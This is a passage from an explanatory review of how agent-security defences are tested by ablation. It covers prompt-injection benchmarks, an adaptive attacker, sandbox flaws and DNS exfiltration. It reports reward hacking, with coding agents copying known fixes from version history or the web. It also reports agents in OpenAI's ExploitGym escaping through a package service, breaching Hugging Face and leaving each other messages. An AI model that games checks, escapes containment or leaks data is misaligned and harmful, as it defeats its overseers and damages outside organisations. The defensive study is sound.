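The sample is small. The full system had no leaks, so all five changes in the message column necessarily go in one direction. The exact two-sided probability of this happening by chance is $2 \times (1/2)^5 = 0.0625$, just above the usual 5% threshold. When the execution boundary is off in both arms, the reference IDs account for six changes, and the probability falls to about 0.03. The shared-memory column has only one or two changes in each comparison, too few to be real evidence by themselves. Ma and Schmid likewise say that the counts support a comparison of the two mechanisms but not precise leak rates.

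The chosen tasks also left little room for an effect, since only 6 of the 24 leaked through messages even with both protections off. In the full benchmark, an undefended agent leaked that way in 460 of the 496 attacked tasks. Ma and Schmid caution that the small set is not meant to match the benchmark.

A comparison with another system, Faramesh, supports the same explanation more strongly. Much like SecureClaw's executor, Faramesh checks an agent's actions before they take effect, but it leaves the protected text with the agents. On the 496 attacked tasks, Faramesh leaked through messages 460 times, the same as with no defence, while SecureClaw leaked once. The two systems differ in other ways, so this is not a clean ablation, but it covers twenty times as many tasks.

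### Testing the execution boundary separately

The test counted leaks between agents, but the execution boundary was built to stop unauthorised actions. The zeros in the second row of that table therefore do not mean that the boundary is useless.

Ma and Schmid tested the executor directly with 25 hostile requests, and it refused all of them. The test assumes a compromised runtime, so they constructed the requests themselves instead of waiting for a model to produce them. The requests included changed recipients, reused approvals, altered or incomplete approvals, approvals moved to another session, and two combinations of such changes.

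Those results cover only the system with the boundary in place. A smaller test on payments compared the system with and without the boundary, using one legitimate transfer and four fraudulent ones, including one that raised a payment from $100 to $10,000 after its approval. Only the legitimate payment went through with the boundary on, but all five went through with it off.

As with some of Commey's attacks, part of that difference follows automatically from removing the check. Two of the frauds forge or reuse an approval, which matters only if a program checks approvals. The changed amount and the changed recipient are better evidence, because they would do damage even in a system that had never used approvals.

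### SecureClaw on full benchmarks

Ma and Schmid also compared complete systems on three benchmarks. ASB (Agent Security Bench) tests whether an attacker can make an agent take an action of the attacker's choosing. DRIFT is a defence inside the runtime that isolates injected instructions and restricts the agent's plan.

| Benchmark | Attacks | Succeed with no defence | Succeed with DRIFT | Succeed with Faramesh | Succeed with SecureClaw |
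|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 629 | 198 | 15 | 144 | 4 |
| ASB | 2,000 | 1,833 | 1,755 | 0 | 0 |
| AgentLeak | 496 | 466 | 358 | 466 | 16 |

Faramesh did as well as SecureClaw on ASB, but the agent completed only 3.7% of its tasks with Faramesh, compared with 88.9% with SecureClaw. With no defense, the agent completed 0.85%, presumably because the attacks usually hijacked it.

Some of SecureClaw's advantage comes from the fixed hints its executor returns after a refusal, such as a suggestion to save a draft and ask for approval. When Ma and Schmid removed these hints, the share of tasks completed fell from 86% to 70% on 50 ASB tasks and from 67% to 40% on 30 tasks in the style of AgentLeak. No attack succeeded with or without the hints. Measuring the hints' benefit requires a live model, because a fixed script can't change its actions in response to them.

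The benchmarks had no person to confirm risky actions, so a program confirmed every request that the policy already allowed. It could not approve requests that the policy forbade. The completion figures therefore apply to a user who never hesitates, and the attack figures do not reflect any protection from a user who spots something wrong.

All of these comparisons used the July 2024 version of gpt-4o-mini, a small model, so the undefended figures are weak evidence of how often a current model would attempt the same attacks. SecureClaw's zero on ASB held for five model versions, with 2,000 attacks on each, while the share of tasks completed ranged from 83.6% to 94.2%. The constant zero makes sense because the executor doesn't use a model to make its decision. The only AgentLeak check on another model covered 50 tasks.

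Chance also affected task completion more than attack success. Ma and Schmid ran the banking and messaging parts of AgentDojo three times, with 249 attacks each time. No attack succeeded in any run. Task completion varied between runs by about 5 percentage points in banking and 8.5 in messaging, enough to hide a modest drop caused by a defence if it were tested in only one run.

### PACE and its eight arms

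Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, went further than single removals and tested every combination of three layers. Their system checks each tool call just before it runs:

- **Path confinement** records where each value came from. It blocks a call if private data or untrusted text could flow into an unsafe action.
- **Capability checks** compare the effects of a call with permissions derived from the user's request. Text written by the model cannot widen those permissions.
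- **Boundary adaptation** adjusts how a decision takes effect when the call is about to run, which mainly reduces needless refusals.

Each layer can be on or off, which gives eight arms. All eight used the same 1,167 cases from eight benchmarks, with Qwen-3.8-27B as the agent's model. The table shows four of those benchmarks. PASB tests personal assistants, and MSB and MCPTox test attacks that arrive through tool servers.

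| Layers switched on | AgentDojo attacks that succeed | PASB attacks that succeed | MSB attacks that succeed | AgentDojo tasks completed | MCPTox requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 41.4% | 24.8% | 76.8% | 42.2% |
| Path confinement | 0% | 31.0% | 7.1% | 13.6% | 78.4% |
| Capability checks | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 64.6% | 99.3% |
| Boundary adaptation | 33.3% | 41.4% | 0% | 76.8% | 0.8% |
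| Path and capability | 0% | 0% | 5.8% | 65.2% | 98.5% |
| Path and boundary | 0% | 39.7% | 0% | 13.6% | 46.5% |
| Capability and boundary | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66.2% | 1.6% |
| All three | 0% | 0% | 0% | 67.2% | 2.3% |

Removing the capability checks from the full system had the largest effect. It let 23 of the 58 PASB attacks (39.7%) succeed, where none had before, and cut the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 67.2% to 13.6%. Unlike a check that only blocks calls, which would normally reduce task completion, these checks can also restore a call that path confinement would otherwise block, if the user's request authorises it.

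Removing boundary adaptation raised refusals on MCPTox from 2.3% to 98.5%. It also let 5.8% of MSB attacks through, so boundary adaptation contributes to security as well as convenience.

The evidence for path confinement is weaker. Removing it did not increase the number of successful attacks on the four benchmarks in the table. On WASP, a benchmark of web tasks, attack success rose from zero to 8.3% in one group and 16.7% in another, but the two groups together have only 24 cases.

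Li, Wang and colleagues ran each arm once, with one seed, and do not claim that any difference is statistically significant. A different seed would not easily explain the 23 extra PASB successes, because Bounite and Iklassov found that seeds have little effect on an overall success rate. The changes on WASP are small enough to be chance.

### Overlap and floors in PACE

In tests on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded when either path confinement or the capability checks alone were removed from the full system. When both were removed, 66 of 198 attacks (33.3%) succeeded. Removing only one layer at a time would not have shown that either layer could stop these attacks without the other, as in the invented test of 20 attacks.

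The two layers are still not interchangeable. Path confinement alone stopped the AgentDojo attacks, but largely by blocking nearly everything. The agent completed 13.6% of its tasks, down from 76.8% with no defence, and it completed none on AgentDyn, another of the benchmarks.

In two benchmark groups, no attack succeeded in any arm, including the one with no defence. Li, Wang and colleagues warn that such zero success rates can hide a layer's benefit. They also note that several smaller combinations do as well as the full system in many rows of the results, so the experiment shows no security benefit unique to the full combination. This does not show that the extra layer adds nothing.

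ASB supplied 280 of the 1,167 cases, and none of its attacks succeeded even without a defence. This is puzzling because in the full ASB benchmark, the same model with no defence let through 88.5% of the attacks in the worst group. The undefended agent in the ablation also completed none of its 280 ASB tasks, so perhaps it failed at the attacker's goals for the same reason it failed at the user's. Whatever the cause, almost a quarter of the cases provide no information about which layer stops an attack.

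The choice of model also limits the ablation. With Qwen, the full system stopped every AgentDojo attack. In the main benchmark runs, the worst group of attacks still succeeded 5.1% of the time with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 8.1% of the time with gpt-5.6-luna, though almost all attacks in that group had succeeded without a defence. Nobody has repeated the eight arms with those models, so it is unknown which layer lets the remaining attacks through.

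How much task completion drops also depends on which cases are tested. PACE lowered completion by at most three percentage points on the full benchmarks, but on the 60 AgentDyn cases in the ablation, completion fell from 66.7% to 33.3%. Anyone deciding whether to deploy such a system would want to test it on their own tasks.

### An attacker that learns from refusals

Li, Wang and colleagues used a second instance of Qwen as the attacker in 30 AgentDojo cases they chose, letting it rewrite the hostile text for up to 50 attempts per case. They showed it what the agent had done and, where relevant, which of PACE's checks had failed. The search succeeded in 21 of the 30 cases against an undefended agent, nine of them only after rewriting the text, and in none against PACE, where the 95% upper limit on the success rate was 11.4%.

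This zero is more informative than most because the agent proposed the attacker's action 157 times, and PACE blocked it each time before it ran.

The search covered only attacks that needed something the user had not authorised. The researchers compared attackers' goals with users' permissions across AgentDojo, and 375 of 629 pairs failed the authorisation check. The search used no cases from the 254 pairs that passed. In attacks of that kind, the agent uses a permission it really has, as it does when it posts a canary to the approved web service. PACE has other checks that may catch some of these attacks, but the 0 of 30 result is not evidence that they do.

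### Zeros that come from the task or the machine

A model can also fail to leak data for reasons unrelated to refusal. In the memory study, three hosted models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5) each completed 40 undefended runs. They usually saved the attacker's address but never sent anything to it. The user had asked only for a draft and supplied no content for it, and the models sent an email to any address in only one of the 120 runs.

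*Injection-Execution Dissociation* then changed the request to supply the content and ask the agent to send the email. GPT-5.4 now included the attacker in 20 of 20 runs, GPT-5.6-sol in 5 and Haiku in 6. An ablation that used the original request would have shown attack rates at or near zero in every arm, which readers could easily have mistaken for resistance to the attack. The new request changed two things at once, so it is unclear whether supplying the content or asking the agent to send the email raised the rates.

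Leaks also depended on what the model had saved in memory. For GPT-5.6-sol and Haiku, 11 of the 17 runs with a plain forwarding rule in memory leaked. None of the other 23 did, including those where the model had saved a warning or a note to verify the rule first. These differences in memory arose in the first session, before the user had asked for any email. Two arms of an ablation could therefore give different results because their models happened to save different notes.

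Setting a model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most likely next word, does not solve this. With the recall tool removed, Qwen-3-32B leaked in none of 40 runs in April, all 40 in June, and none of seven in a later rerun. All the runs within each batch gave the same result, so a confidence interval based on a single batch would have been narrow and misleading.

The study therefore attributes a drop in successful attacks to a defence only if the attack succeeds against the undefended agent again after the model server restarts, and the two arms behave alike until the defence first acts. With one version of GLM-4.7-Flash, successful attacks fell from 100% to zero when a filter removed email addresses from recalled notes. This result failed the second condition, because the two arms had already diverged in the first session, before the agent had recalled anything. Switching on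 the filter had also added a tool to the model's list, which may have changed the model's behaviour even though the model never called it.

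## What deployed sandboxes and incidents show

The removal experiments mostly tested defences that the researchers had built or modelled. A sandbox in daily use may not enforce the restrictions its operator thinks it does, and the operator may only find out from a test or an incident.

### Writes and deletions in a Windows sandbox

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* both predicts what a sandbox would do and tests the real one. In its Windows system, a policy gate reviews each command, and an operating-system sandbox confines those it allows. In the main benchmark, a set of rules replaced the sandbox and predicted which commands it would refuse. According to these rules, adding the sandbox would cut the success rate of 117 attacks from 30.8% to 7.7%.

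The study then ran 94 of the attack commands on the real sandbox. Of the 66 that tested it, 5 (7.6%) took effect. The close match with the prediction is a coincidence, because the rules had predicted that five of the 94 commands would take effect, and none of those five did.

The only clear escape was the deletion of the decoy outside the workspace. Three of the other commands deleted files inside it, and the agent's own scratch files made the last result unclear. Work with the real sandbox exposed three errors in the rules:

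- The rules assumed that a sandbox that refuses to write a file also refuses to delete it. The real sandbox refused writes outside the workspace on every volume (a separately formatted part of the machine's storage, such as a second drive). It refused deletions only on the volume that held the workspace.
- The rules treated some commands that only read files as writes. They had predicted that the sandbox would block 11 of 54 legitimate tasks, but five of those only read files, which the sandbox allows.
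- The rules left out the agent's ability to ask for wider access. In an unattended run, the agent made one such request without being told to, and the sandbox refused because nobody was there to approve it. The study did not test how a person would answer.

The remaining six tasks were blocked because the gate and the sandbox had different lists of allowed directories. The gate allowed work in the temporary directory and the workspace, but the sandbox allowed writing only in the session's working directory, so a task could pass the gate and then fail.

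The effects in this test were changes to files, not leaks. The error about deletions still matters for the running example, because each kind of access needs its own check. A developer who confirms that the agent cannot overwrite the SSH key does not yet know whether it can read the key.

The study also ran the commands with the sandbox switched off. In 88 valid pairs of runs, 45 commands went from refused to executed, and none went the other way. Switching off the sandbox also turned off the approval step, so the sandbox may not account for all 45. But approvals had stopped only 4 of the 94 commands in the first run, so the sandbox probably accounts for most of them.

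Six commands are missing from this comparison because they could have damaged the live installation. In an earlier attempt without the sandbox, two commands had reached that installation over a network share and deleted a protected file. A check on the file detected the change, and the file was restored. The deletion showed that a separate copy of the installation was no substitute for a disposable machine.

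### Arctic-SWE's start-up checks

In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a sandbox with a different purpose. They train coding models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it completes a task. The tasks are real bugs from public software projects that already have published fixes. An agent with a shell can look for the fix in the project's version history or on the internet, and training then rewards it for doing so.

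Models quickly learn to look at later versions of a project when its version history is left in place. In one such training run, the share of attempts that did this rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200.

Liu and colleagues therefore remove the later history before the agent starts. They let the run continue if this clean-up fails, because they did not want a slow clean-up command to end an attempt. A failure could then go unnoticed, so they now check that the project has no named branches or links to outside copies left. Using this check, they found that an earlier run had gone 240 steps without the protection.

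They treat the network in a similar way. A rule outside the sandbox blocks all outgoing connections except a tunnel to the training system and a package proxy that requires a login. When each sandbox starts, a probe tries to connect to three addresses where cloud machines commonly fetch their credentials, and the run stops if any of them responds.

The probe tests whether the rule is working, which a configuration file cannot show. But it tries only three addresses, only at start-up, and does not test ordinary internet addresses or name lookups. Getting no response is also weaker evidence than getting one, because the machine may not have a credential service. Trying the same addresses from outside the sandbox, where they should respond, would show whether the rule was blocking them.

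Liu and colleagues also state the principle that "proxy configuration is connectivity, not containment." An agent can unset its proxy settings, so only the rule at the network layer contains it.

Nine of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs, had tests that needed the internet. With internet access blocked in the sandbox, even a correct fix would have failed those tests, so Liu and colleagues left the nine tasks out.

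### Cursor's test of two routes to the answer

Liu and colleagues cite a related result from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, published on Cursor's site, Jain compares benchmark scores with and without access to known fixes. In the stricter version, the agent gets a copy of the project without its history, and a proxy blocks internet access except to approved package registries, which are public collections of software packages.

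On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, Claude Opus 4.8's score at its highest effort setting fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

This resembles an ablation because the same models attempted the same benchmark with and without a set of controls. However, Cursor closed both routes at once, so the results don't show how much each contributed to the drop. Measuring that would require two more arms, each closing only one route.

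Jain also had a model check 731 of Opus 4.8's attempts for copied answers. It found that the agent had taken the fix from the web in 57% of them and from the project's history in 9%. Liu and colleagues report these figures as shares of the cheating attempts, but on Cursor's page they are shares of all attempts.

These counts suggest the web was the more important route, but they don't measure how far the score would fall if only the web were blocked. An agent that loses web access may search the history instead, as GPT-5.1 searched its documents when it lost the tool for recalling notes.

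An agent may also use a route it does not need. According to Jain, 63% of Opus 4.8's successful solutions copied the fix. The model scored 87.1%, so it copied the fix in about 55 of every 100 tasks. Closing both routes lowered the score by only 14 points, so the model could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in a smaller test. A model with 27 billion parameters passed 50% of its trials in the closed sandbox and 65% (39 of 60) with both routes open. That rise amounts to only nine extra successes, but 19 of the 39 successes used a known fix. Seventeen of the 19 used the history and seven used the network, so at least five used both. The history was the more common route here, the opposite of Cursor's result.

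These experiments did not measure exfiltration, because the agents were bringing public information in, and there was no secret to protect and no forbidden recipient. An agent can find an answer in a project's local history without sending anything off the machine. Network access is more relevant because fetching a page sends a request, which can carry data. Blocking general web access should therefore stop many leaks too.

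The benchmark score would still not show whether data leaked. An agent could send out the canary and then fail the task, or solve the task by copying a fix without sending out anything private. Some of the drop in score may also come from losing access to legitimate documentation.

For the older Claude Opus 4.6, closing both routes changed the score by less than one point, so a test with that model alone would have made the open routes look harmless. Jain also found that agents tried to copy answers more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping.

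### A package service with its own internet access

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used a permitted internal service to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test. Many of the agents were looking for the test's answers.

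OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that the agents' containers had no direct internet connection. The agents could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory had internet access so that it could download packages, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents found flaws that let them use this access for other requests.

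The boundary covered the agents' own connections but not Artifactory. An unconfined package cache on loopback has the same weakness, and both setups break Lampson's transitivity rule.

On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt even though the sandbox had failed, but the agent then got out through Artifactory. Other agents had reached the internet through Artifactory the day before, so a stronger virtual machine would probably not have kept this one offline.

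Artifactory also connected agents that were supposed to work separately. Many of them shared one login and left messages for each other in the service's storage. Lampson classed this kind of leak as "storage". Rebuilding Artifactory in early July erased the messages, but the agents had a new message board by 8 July.

Data left through these routes. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and to several credentials used by its services. OpenAI later added that the agents had downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also copied some of the private evaluation data held on Hugging Face into a public dataset. One of OpenAI's secrets, the key Artifactory used to sign logins, ended up on an outside site.

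GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) draws a general lesson for anyone who uses an allowlist: an agent that takes over a permitted service gains whatever access that service has. GitLab makes four recommendations:

- Block the parts of the service that an ordinary client never uses, such as its administration pages.
- Let the service connect only to the package registries it needs.
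- Watch for unusual traffic, such as large outgoing transfers.
- Secure any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it were on the public internet.

A broker has wider access than the agent by design, so a flaw in it could open the same kind of route. This is a reason to keep the broker's code small and its list of destinations short, and to enforce that list with a network rule the broker cannot change.

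### Which fix would have been enough

An incident proves that a path existed in one configuration, but we can't tell from it which extra layer would have closed that path, because nobody repeated the same events with that layer in place.

The events of July come closer to a before-and-after comparison than most incidents do. On 5 and 6 July, after finding that agents had taken over Artifactory, OpenAI removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable parts of the service and restricted the requests that agents could make. Security evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet through Artifactory again. The three changes together were therefore not enough, but this doesn't show that any particular additional change would have stopped the agents.

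Limiting Artifactory to package registries, as GitLab recommends, looks like the most direct fix, because it would have removed the general internet access that the agents used. It would not have closed WebCache, a second service that let some workloads view web content under central controls. On 26 May, agents used WebCache to reach Hugging Face and create a repository there, with login tokens that other people had exposed online. OpenAI found no evidence linking that activity to the July break-in.

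Within days of discovering its agents' role on 20 July, OpenAI required a microVM for all workloads in this research environment, initially blocked all their outgoing connections, and removed Artifactory. It also plans two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk workloads, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure. These measures address the routes the agents used, but because OpenAI introduced them together, it will be hard to tell which ones were necessary.

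OpenAI makes the stronger claim that its current monitoring system, which checks the reasoning models write as they work, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But an alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

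OpenAI also found that its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the system prompt and runtime from its products. However, the route through Artifactory remains open to an agent that still tries to attack.

The public record has gaps too. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the request covered only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excludes the earlier uses of Artifactory. Early accounts can be incomplete. GitLab's analysis of 12 August describes an escape within an hour, while OpenAI's report two weeks later dates the first internet access through Artifactory to 26 May.

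Replaying an incident, as Commey did with ten disclosed incidents, can provide the comparison that the incident itself lacks. To replay this incident, a tester would need a vulnerable package service and a second service like WebCache, and would need to test each proposed fix separately.

### Evaluation machines believed to be offline

Anthropic disclosed a simpler failure on 30 July 2026. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. The evaluators wrongly believed that the machines were offline. There was no network block in place, whereas the agents at OpenAI had to find a way around one.

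A start-up probe suits this problem well if it tries an ordinary internet address, because Arctic-SWE's three credential addresses might all fail to respond even on a machine with full internet access. The probe should try to reach a server that the tester controls, and the run should stop if the server logs a connection.

### AWS's sandbox mode and name lookups

A machine can also remain online because its "sandbox" setting allows more than the name suggests. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a Code Interpreter that runs code for AI agents and has a restricted setting called Sandbox Mode. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* describes research by Phantom Labs, which found that this mode still resolved outside domain names. The researchers used these lookups to extract the contents of files while the environment kept reporting that network access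 was disabled.

AWS reviewed the findings and said that the mode was working as intended. It changed the documentation to state that Sandbox Mode allows name lookups and limited external access. The two sides therefore agree on what the mode does but not on whether it is a flaw. Either way, data could leak from a sandbox that a user had relied on to contain it.

To leak data through name lookups, the code also needed access to that data. Infosecurity Magazine notes that a default role in AWS's starter toolkit could give the code read access to every storage bucket in the account and full access to stored secrets. A narrower role would have reduced what an attacker could take, even with name lookups still working. Researchers demonstrated the method, and Infosecurity Magazine does not report that anyone used it to steal a customer's data.

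A customer can check for this path by running a name server for a test domain and looking up a unique name from inside the sandbox. If the name appears in the server's log, data can leave that way, whatever the sandbox reports about its own network. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo advises customers to move sensitive workloads to VPC mode, which places the interpreter in a private network they configure. That network may also resolve outside names, so it is worth repeating the test after the move.
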